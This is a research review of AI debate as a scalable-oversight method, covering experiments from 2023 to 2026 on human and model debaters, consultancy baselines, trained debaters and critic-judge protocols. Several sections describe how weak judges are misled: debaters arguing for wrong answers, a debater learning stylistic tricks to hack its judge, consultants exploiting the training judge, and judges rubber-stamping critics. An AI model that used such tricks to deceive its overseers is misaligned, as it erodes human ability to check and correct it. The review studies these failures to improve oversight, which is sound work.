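In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the entire story from the judge and used better debaters. Their 19 participants, all at New York University, included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. The debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time. The judge, debater A and debater B then took turns in that order, so debater B spoke last in each later round, but chance decided which debater had the correct answer. The judge could ask questions and chose when to end the debate.

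Judges scored log₂ p − 0.05t points, where p was the final probability they gave to the correct answer and t was the number of extra rounds they requested. A judge who requested none and gave each answer 50% would score −1. A judge who was 90% sure would benefit from another round if it raised that confidence by about 2 percentage points.

Debate was compared with consultancy, in which the consultant's assigned answer was wrong half the time. Consultants could write twice as much per round as each debater, which kept the amount of text equal between the two formats.

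| Expert | Judge accuracy, consultancy | Judge accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

Human debates were also shorter than human consultancies, with an average of 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and they revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%). Judges scored an average of −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The consultancy judges would have scored better on average by declaring 50% at the start.

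This was the first evidence that debate could help a judge on a realistic task, and it changed how researchers read the 2022 results. Michael and colleagues attributed the difference to three changes: the judges depended on the debaters, the judges could ask questions, and the debates had no fixed end, so a false claim could always be answered. They also noted that when skilled humans argued instead of GPT-4, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. If that pattern held, debate would become more useful as models improved.

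The evidence for this was weak. The 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.04), and remained so when the team allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.049). Neither GPT-4 figure differed significantly from either human figure. The team also started collecting consultancies in June 2023, four months after the first debates, with a somewhat different mix of participants.

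GPT-4 got these results because it repeated quotes it had already used, rarely engaged with its opponent and was poor at deception. Judges picked the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong one, whereas human consultants in the same position fooled them 40% of the time.

### Models that argue well

A few months later, language models were debating well enough to help judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the newer GPT-4-Turbo and strengthened it with best-of-16 sampling. The model wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a second copy that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time.

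| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5%, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between a judge with no help and a judge with full access. The human figures come from 21 judges and 47 questions, except the 60%, which the judges scored on a separate set of 24 questions. Debate's advantage over consultancy is better established than in the 2023 study, because it was significant at p = 0.001 and appeared in every earlier trial in which Khan and colleagues compared the two.

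Khan and colleagues drew the finding in their paper's title from a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength. They rated the debaters with Elo, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat. Stronger debaters gained more when they argued for the correct answer than when they argued for the wrong one, and judges were more accurate when two copies of a strong debater faced each other. In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

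Because the ratings depend only on who wins, a developer could improve debaters in this way without an answer key. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that training models to win debates might make their debates more truthful. But they had not trained the debaters for this tournament. Best-of-N can only choose among speeches the model already writes, and the benefit levelled off at 16 drafts. Reinforcement learning can push a model much further towards whatever the judge likes.

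The models were also worse at arguing for wrong answers because their developers had trained them to be honest. Some conceded the debate when they had to defend a wrong answer, which made the judge's job trivial. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing tempting wrong answers, but they could not say how well debate would work with models willing and able to deceive.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

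Two years before their paper on debate training, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined whether these gains depended on hiding the text from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), they ran debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models of different strength, the strongest being Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

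Debate gave higher judge accuracy than consultancy on every type of task. The harder comparison was with direct answering, where the judge simply answers the question alone. With a hidden article, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When nothing was hidden, the results on the text tasks depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
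- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters, did worse with debate.

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges because both were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. With these judges, they saw little or no benefit from debate.

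Khan and colleagues had run into the same problem in preliminary work. When GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten standard benchmarks, debate did worse than the best ordinary prompting method on all but one. GPT-4 debaters also did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on a broad test of academic knowledge. The researchers recommended QuALITY as a test bed because it made the judge depend on the debaters.

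Stronger debaters improved judge accuracy in the nine-task study, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found, and mostly on the tasks with a hidden article. Kenton and colleagues called their results weakly promising. They suspected that poor judging was part of the reason, because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates, and suggested fine-tuning models to judge them.

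### Why hidden evidence flatters debate

A judge who cannot see the story starts near 50% accuracy, so almost any genuine information about it will help. Debaters can supply this by quoting the story, and the judge can trust the quotes because software has checked them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the judge reading passages of the story, which would happen even if neither debater answered the other.

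Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes mattered by running debates with quotes only, arguments only, and both. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments reduced accuracy because free prose gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. The crowd workers of 2022 had also benefited from quotes but not from arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

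Few other subjects offer anything like a verified quote. A debater can point to a step in a proof and claim it is invalid, but the judge can already see the step and still has to work out whether the claim is true. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without the quotation tool, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

There is still a reasonable case for hiding the text from the judge. A developer cannot read every file that a coding agent has read, and a debate that picks out the few relevant lines would save a lot of work. Michael and colleagues made a similar argument, noting that their debates settled questions while revealing only 3.5% of a story. But this argument supports debate only as a way to save reading time. In the nine-task study, every judge did better by reading the article than by following a debate about it. Oversight of very capable models must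 also cover cases where the judge has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

### Why a consultant forced to lie is a weak baseline

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent the worst case of training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and models learn to be convincing either way, so they made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used the same design, as did Kenton and colleagues in their main comparison, though Kenton and colleagues said that this form of consultancy was probably easy to beat.

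An invented example shows why. Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the consultant must defend the wrong answer half of the time, the judge is right in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of cases. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer, and chooses correctly 85% of the time, the same judge is right in 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 10% = 78% of cases. The baseline that debate has to beat has risen by 28 percentage points, although the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

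Fabien Roger proposed this fairer version, open consultancy, in March 2024. Kenton and colleagues tested it, along with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. They did this by selecting existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice, rather than running new conversations.

Debate's advantage in overall accuracy disappeared. Judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate on tasks with a hidden article, and about equally accurate in both on the other tasks. But in open consultancy, the judge believed the consultant about as often when the consultant was wrong as when it was right, much like the judge in the example. In open debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong answer and somewhat worse at accepting a correct one.

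Whether debate or consultancy is better depends on the use. Someone who only wants the most accurate answers might as well trust the consultant. But a judge who approves right and wrong answers equally often is useless as a training signal, however high the accuracy, because the MCC of those verdicts is zero. The open comparison therefore removes debate's apparent lead in accuracy but gives a better reason than the original one to try debate as a source of reward.

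### The first trained debaters

None of the debaters in these experiments, human or model, had been trained to debate against a judge. Radhakrishnan, working at Anthropic, made the first attempt at such training and described it in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). Earlier models at the company had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan used a single round. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one speech about a QuALITY story without seeing the other's.

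The judge, another Claude 2 model, gave each answer a raw score, and each speech's reward was its own answer's score minus the other's. If the judge scored answer A 1.5 higher than answer B, the speech for A received a reward of +1.5 and the speech for B received −1.5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, then updated the debater. In the main experiment, the judge also received supervised training on the correct answers.

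After 50 steps, judge accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%. The trained debaters won more often than their earlier versions, and Radhakrishnan judged from reading about 30 debates that their arguments had improved.

The debaters probably contributed little to the 4.6-point gain. Radhakrishnan tested the judge from each stage of training on debates by debaters of every strength, so the figures measure how much the judge had learned. Judge accuracy barely changed with debater strength. Radhakrishnan did not train consultants, so there is no way to tell whether having an opponent made any difference.

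An earlier version of the experiment, with a judge that did not learn, showed a small case of judge hacking. In the discussion below the report, a member of the project explained that the debater had picked up stylistic tricks, such as beginning its defence of a wrong answer by admitting that the other answer might seem correct "at first glance". Training the judge alongside the debater fixed this but required an answer key. Radhakrishnan planned to train a judge on tasks with known answers and then freeze it for new ones, which would mean the debater was again optimising against a fixed judge.

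Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept their judge fixed and also trained consultants. Their debater was a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and their judge was GPT-4-Turbo. They first fine-tuned the judge on verdicts by human judges, because the original version sided with consultants 72% of the time. Debates had two rounds, with both sides writing at once in each. Training went through four steps:

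1. The debater learned to imitate transcripts by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo.
2. It then debated copies of itself. On one side, it wrote two versions of each speech, so every debate branched into four complete transcripts.
3. The judge read each transcript and stated its confidence in that side. A closing speech earned the confidence from its own transcript, and an opening speech earned the average over the two transcripts that grew out of it.
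4. A modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the better speech in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, while discouraging large departures from the starting model.

Ordinary DPO records only which of two speeches is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches earned confidences c₀ and c₁, the model learned to prefer the first with probability

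P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(c₀ − c₁)))

If the judge's confidences for the two speeches are 0.8 and 0.6, the target is about 0.80. If the judge finds both speeches equally convincing, the target is 0.5, so the model is not trained to favour either. The researchers collected 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between copies of the trained model. The gain appeared both on questions the starting model could answer itself and on questions it got wrong. Training consultants in the same way raised the judge's rate of agreement with them from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

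Debaters and consultants learned different habits in training. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before training. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Debaters' success with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with GPT-4o, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge used in training.

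To find out what the opponent contributed, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger baselines. In the first, the judge assessed a separate consultant for each answer, and the researchers averaged its verdicts. In the second, the judge read both consultants' speeches side by side. The consultants never saw each other's speeches in either baseline.

| What the judge reads | Average judge accuracy |
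|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between a lone consultant and a debate come from hearing both cases and comparing them directly. The debaters' replies to each other account for at most two points, and some of that probably reflects better habits they had learned in training. The paper therefore supports training with an opponent more than it supports rebuttal, which Irving and colleagues had considered a main reason debate should work.

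### Little effect from extra rounds

| Study | Rounds compared | Effect on judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, human judges | 1 and 2 | None detected |
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | No comparison; the judge decided when to stop | Unknown |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 1 to 6 | Best after 1 or 2 |
| Kenton and colleagues, model judges | 1 and 3 | None detected |
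| Radhakrishnan, model judge | No comparison; 1 round only | Unknown |
| Arnesen and colleagues, model judge | 1 and 2, with separately trained debaters | Equally accurate |

Khan and colleagues ran the longest debates. Their strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, kept its accuracy over six rounds, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second. They inferred that the debater with the wrong answer grew more persuasive over the debate. They still used three rounds in their main experiments, because three is the fewest that lets a debater make a case, attack the opponent's case and defend its own. They did not vary the number of rounds for human judges, 44% of whom said more than three would be useful. Unlike debate, consultancy improved with length, possibly because the judge could ask more questions and became less trusting.

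The only hint in favour of longer debates comes from Michael and colleagues' analysis of judges' mistakes. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they had stopped immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues proposed making judges wait one more round in such cases, but nobody tested whether this would have corrected the verdicts. Comparing their short and long debates would not show whether length helps, since judges presumably continued longer on hard questions.

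Poor debating could explain why extra rounds had no effect. In Khan and colleagues' study, the debater with the correct answer chose weak quotes in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, and failed to respond properly to the opponent in 26%. Further rounds help little if a debater repeats old quotes. Kenton and colleagues thought that training might teach models to use later rounds better. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters and still found two rounds no better than one, but their model was small and may never have learned to rebut well.

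These comparisons also provide little evidence about who should speak last, because in most of them both sides gained a speech at the same time. Kenton and colleagues did compare simultaneous speeches with alternating ones, in which the second debater could answer the first debater's final speech and get no reply. They found no significant difference in judge accuracy. But the speaking order was random, so an advantage for the last speaker would have helped the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others. Average accuracy could have stayed the same even if that advantage was large.

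### Untested at the end of 2024

Every debater in these experiments defended one of two answers that somebody else had written. Training could therefore make a model better at arguing, but no one measured whether it made the model better at solving problems. When debaters write their own answers, both answers may be wrong.

The trained debaters had also worked only with stories hidden from the judge. Researchers had tested debate at test time with judges who could see the evidence, with mixed results. Arnesen and colleagues mentioned a more encouraging study by George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller, in which GPT-3.5 successfully judged debates between GPT-4-level models on multiple-choice knowledge questions. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to judges who see all the evidence, with stronger models and harder tasks.

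No one had yet done a long run of reinforcement learning against a frozen judge. Radhakrishnan's main experiment ran reinforcement learning for only 50 steps and kept correcting the judge with the true answers. Arnesen and colleagues froze the judge, but they trained on two fixed batches of speeches, which gave the debater few chances to find and exploit the judge's weaknesses. Neither experiment could show whether an opponent delays reward over-optimisation or prevents it.

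## May and June 2026: One critique does as well as a full debate at test time

Elasky and colleagues studied a case that the reading-comprehension studies had mostly avoided, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer but may not be able to tell whether the answer is right. In a first attempt in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported in *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* that debate produced less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and more accurate ones in only one. Judges did as well or better when they saw the proposed answers with no speeches. In the worst case, two proposers debated their solutions to coding tasks, and the judge approved 90% of the wrong ones, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% with no speeches.

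Elasky and Nakasako thought the false approvals happened because a judge who sees two confident debaters assumes one of them must be right. By May, Elasky and colleagues attributed them to faulty benchmark tasks instead. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints, which makes ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but its test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote code that followed the instructions, and the judge approved it, but it failed the test. The researchers found at least one such flaw in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks and chose other tasks for their main experiments. They also stopped using two proposers, because debaters judged only on their own answers have no reason to engage with each other.

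### The protocol and the four formats

The new protocol has one proposer and one critic, both copies of the same model, and a weaker judge:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it, reasons about it and declares whether it agrees. Both players can see this reasoning, and neither can change position afterwards.
3. The players make two rounds of speeches, writing at the same time in each round. The judge's transcript puts the critic's speech second.
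4. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the transcript, and decides whether the solution is correct.

The prompt for the coding tasks describes the exchange as a collaborative review. Elasky and colleagues compared four formats to find out which part of the exchange helps.

| Format | What the judge reads besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Openings-only consultancy | Solution |
| Consultancy | Solution and two speeches defending it |
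| Openings-only debate | Solution, critic's position and reasoning |
| Debate | Solution, critic's position and reasoning, two rounds of speeches by both players |

Openings-only debate corresponds to AB, except that the critic can agree. The judge usually saw the same solution in every format, so differences between verdicts come from the speeches.

### Gains over consultancy

The May paper covers five pairs of models. The gains in the last column are in points of macro-F1, with 95% confidence intervals.

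| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
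| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |

The paper's introduction reports gains of 7 to 16 points for debate over consultancy. The lower figure comes from a second run of the larger Qwen pair with a simpler judge prompt. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example independently, which sometimes led the judge to invent bugs. In one case, the judge rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed, citing an error that the line above explicitly prevented. The simpler prompt raised the score for consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774 and for debate only from 0.833 to 0.847, reducing the gain from 14.1 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more robust estimate. They did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains may also depend partly on wording.

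The June version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics results for three of the pairs to those in the May version. It reports that debate helped on five of the eight combinations of models and task and had no effect on "the other two", but there are three others: the smaller Qwen pair on code and on maths, and gpt-oss on code.

They had left maths out of the first version of their post. They explained there that models often reached correct final answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems released in the previous few months. This makes a critic's objections to the steps less useful.

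Adding a second consultant did not help the judge as adding a critic did. When Elasky and colleagues had two consultants independently solve each coding problem and defend their own solutions, the judge's macro-F1 did not change significantly for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller pair. The second consultant in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment had helped because it argued for the rival answer, but here the second consultant did not discuss the first consultant's solution.

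### What the rebuttals added

The June post gives the judge's macro-F1 in all four formats.

| Task | Debaters | Debate | Openings-only debate | Consultancy | Openings-only consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
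| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Adding the two rounds of speeches to the critic's opening raised the score in four rows and lowered it in the other four. Most changes were under 2 points. For the three pairs that benefited from debate in the May paper, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the speeches on 94% to 99% of problems.

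The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdicts more often. On code, the extra speeches moved 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection. False approvals rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of all verdicts while false rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%, so its error rate stayed about the same. A proposer in training might learn to exploit this added leniency.

Stopping after the critic's opening also saves money. For one logic puzzle, the critique and verdict cost about $0.13 with the Gemini models, compared with $0.49 for a full debate. With the Claude models, they cost $0.76, compared with $1.55. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend one answer, one independent critique and one verdict when the aim is only to label an answer right or wrong.

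The rebuttals may have added so little because they had few false critiques to correct. A proposer's reply can rescue a correct answer only if the critic has attacked it, and critics who were free to agree rarely attacked correct answers. They rejected a correct answer in 0.8% of the Gemini debates, 1.7% of the Claude debates and 3.5% of the larger Qwen pair's coding debates. One of these critics traced a correct program by hand but left out a step that updates a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same flawed trace. Rebuttals are meant to expose this kind of mistake, but it was too rare to affect the totals. A critic rewarded for every rejection would probably make many more false objections.

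The experiment also did not compare AB with ABA, because the full debate gave both players more speeches and the critic's speech came last in the transcript. It did not test how rebuttals affect training either. Kenton and colleagues later found that the proposer's reply helped in training when the judge was weak.

### How the baseline changes the result

Elasky and colleagues mainly compared debate with consultancy. Openings-only consultancy is the better comparison for anyone choosing a training method because it is almost the same as plain RLAIF, and it is sometimes harder to beat.

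The gpt-oss pair on maths counts as one of the five successes because debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points. But the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer and 0.746 after a debate. The consultant's speeches had made the judge less accurate, and debate only avoided that loss. With the larger Qwen pair on maths, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points but beat the answer alone by only 4.9. With the smaller Qwen pair, the judge scored 5 points lower after a full debate than it did with no speeches.

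The three large gains on code and logic are still large against the stricter baseline, at 15 to 19 points. Debate therefore clearly beat the closest match to plain RLAIF in three of the eight combinations, did somewhat better in one, and made little difference or did worse in the other four.

The baseline also affects which errors debate appears to prevent. Elasky and colleagues emphasise that debate stops judges from approving wrong answers, which is true compared with consultancy. For the Claude pair, false approvals fell from 27.7% of verdicts after consultancy to 18.5% after debate. But when the judge, Opus 4.5, saw only the answer, 16.0% of its verdicts were false approvals and 21.0% were false rejections. Compared with that baseline, debate slightly raised false approvals and cut false rejections to 0.8%. Opus 4.5 could solve few of the puzzles itself and tended to reject correct answers,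 so debate helped mainly by giving it a reason to accept them. The Gemini judge and the larger Qwen judge did approve fewer wrong answers after a debate than when they saw the answer alone.

### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checks the critic's claims rather than summarising them as testimony. The next table compares the five pairs in the May paper on these conditions. The critics' scores follow from the error rates the paper reports. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked something themselves, such as by tracing the code by hand or testing a new case.

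| Debaters and task | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer only | Judge's macro-F1, with critique | Judge checked, answer only | Judge checked, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, logic | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 61% | 25% |
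| gpt-oss-120B, code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 67% | 16% |

In the first three rows the critic was much better than the judge, and the judge's score rose to about the critic's level. In the last two rows the judge had little or nothing to gain from the critic, and it checked far less often once it had a critique to read.

In a programming problem called "Construct a tree", a critique worked as intended by reducing a hard question about the whole program to a sum that the judge could check. The task is to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, or to report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only values of s below n. A judge who saw only the program reran the examples from the problem statement and approved it. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found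 that the smallest tree has a sum of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge failed on an easier case. The critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. In its table of checks, the judge credited the program with a special rule for n = 0 that was not in the code, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

A model can be better at checking answers than at finding them and still write critiques that do not help. All the debater models, including those with unhelpful critiques, judged answers correctly more often (76% to 91%) than they solved the problems (60% to 74%). The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of checking, because a random guess about whether an answer is right succeeds half of the time.

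The evidence for the two conditions is limited. Both held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The figures on checking also rely on Claude Opus, which read the transcripts and filled in a questionnaire about each verdict, and no person verified a sample of its labels. The drop from 67% to 16% is probably too large to be explained by labelling errors, but the exact percentages are less certain.

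Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions on a small set of problems with known answers before using debate to produce rewards. The results would apply only to the models as they were at the start of training.

### Checking the critic or copying it

Judges may rely on the critic more than the rates of checking suggest. Elasky and colleagues gave the coding transcripts of the larger Qwen pair to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. They tried both judges with the original prompt and the simpler one.

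| Judge | Prompt | Openings-only consultancy | Openings-only debate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

A better judge or a better prompt improved verdicts when the judge saw only the answers, but neither made any difference once the judge had a critique. The score stayed at about 0.85, close to the critic's own 0.86. If the judges had examined the critiques independently, the stronger judge should have caught more of the critic's mistakes, although it was a copy of the critic and may have been prone to the same ones. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank to 1.9 points and was not significant.

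In the June post, Elasky and colleagues give more direct evidence by comparing the judges' recall when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies correctly. For the larger Qwen pair, it fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. It fell from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair. They concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though the prompt told them to verify the solution themselves.

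Part of this fall would happen even without copying, because critics tend to be wrong about hard problems, and judges also do badly on those. Comparing each judge's verdicts on the same problems with and without a critique would separate the two effects, but the post does not include that comparison. The high rates of checking in the May paper do not rule out copying either, because they cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can do a genuine check while looking only where the critic has pointed.

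A judge who mostly adopts the critic's opinion still gives better verdicts when the critic is honest and more capable. But the verdicts are then only as trustworthy as the critic, and scalable oversight is meant for models whose honesty the developer cannot assume.

### The dispute over macro-F1

In the comments below *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Julian Michael, the first author of the 2023 study of human debaters, questioned whether macro-F1 was a fair measure. Judges approve more answers after consultancy than after debate, and a judge who approves nearly everything gets a lower macro-F1 than one who approves half, even if neither can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If half of the answers are correct, a judge who approves half of them at random has an expected macro-F1 of about 0.50, while one who approves nine in ten at random has about 0.40. Debate could therefore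 appear to improve judgement by 10 points merely by making judges approve less often.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that this could happen and calculated how much it mattered for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge approved 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges approving answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point, whereas the measured gain was 14 points.

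They also reported the gains in accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers the judge approves and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A judge that decides at random has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever its approval rate.

| Task | Debaters | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in balanced accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +14.0 | +14.0 | +10.8 |
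| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | +15.7 | +13.1 | +10.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | +15.5 | +6.3 | +2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | +6.4 | +5.8 | +5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | +3.4 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | +14.0 | +14.3 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.6 |

The same five combinations show a significant gain on both of the added measures. Elasky and colleagues found the same with a third measure, Youden's J. This is not independent support, because J is 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the format with the higher balanced accuracy always has the higher J.

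The reply answers Michael's objection for code and logic. On maths, the larger Qwen pair gains 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 in accuracy, so the choice of measure does matter there. When a judge rejects almost nothing, catching even a few wrong answers sharply raises its F1 score on wrong answers. All of these gains are relative to consultancy, so they don't settle the question of the baseline.

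The reply contains one error. It describes the Opus judge as approving every answer in consultancy, with a macro-F1 of 0.378, but the post's results give 0.615.

### A critic who is free to agree

Michael also objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer is not an adversary, and that the method sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with an assistant. Michael thinks research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial case.

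Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial. To make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible, they had followed Kenton's advice and dropped the forced opposition that Kenton and colleagues used in their 2024 open debates. They plan to train models on both their own format and a zero-sum one.

For training on the cooperative format, they suggested that one player should gain and the other lose when the players disagree. When they agree, both should lose if the answer is wrong and get nothing otherwise. If the gains and losses are equal, a critic gains on average from attacking a correct answer only when it has a better than even chance of fooling the judge. Under Kenton and colleagues' 2026 rule, where the critic gets 1 − r, the critic gains from every vote against the proposer. The cooperative rule gives the critic less reason to invent flaws, but two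 players with the same weights could learn to agree on answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

Michael's objection limits what the results can show about safety. The critics were commercial and open models that had not been trained to win debates, and they usually objected because they had found something that looked wrong. The experiments therefore measure how much a weak judge gains from a more capable and mostly honest adviser, not how it would fare against a critic that had learned to mislead it. The falls in recall suggest it would fare badly against such a critic.

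### Few pairs and no training

The eight combinations come from only five pairs of models, and each judge belongs to the same model family as its debaters. A commenter on the post pointed out that a judge might find arguments from its own family easier to follow but might also share the debaters' blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were more likely and promised to test judges from other families, but the post includes no results from those tests.

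The logic results come from only 120 puzzles, so their confidence intervals are wide. The null results on code are more precise, though Elasky and colleagues note that their experiments could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

None of these experiments involved training. In the closest test to optimisation, from the February study, Elasky and Nakasako drew four versions of each speech and kept the highest-scoring one. On ARC-AGI puzzles with a single proposer from the GPT-5 family, this raised judge accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate but lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. On the coding tasks, the same selection slightly favoured consultancy. Selection improved only the speeches, whereas training would also change the solutions.

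## Summer 2026: Two small tests of debate as a reward

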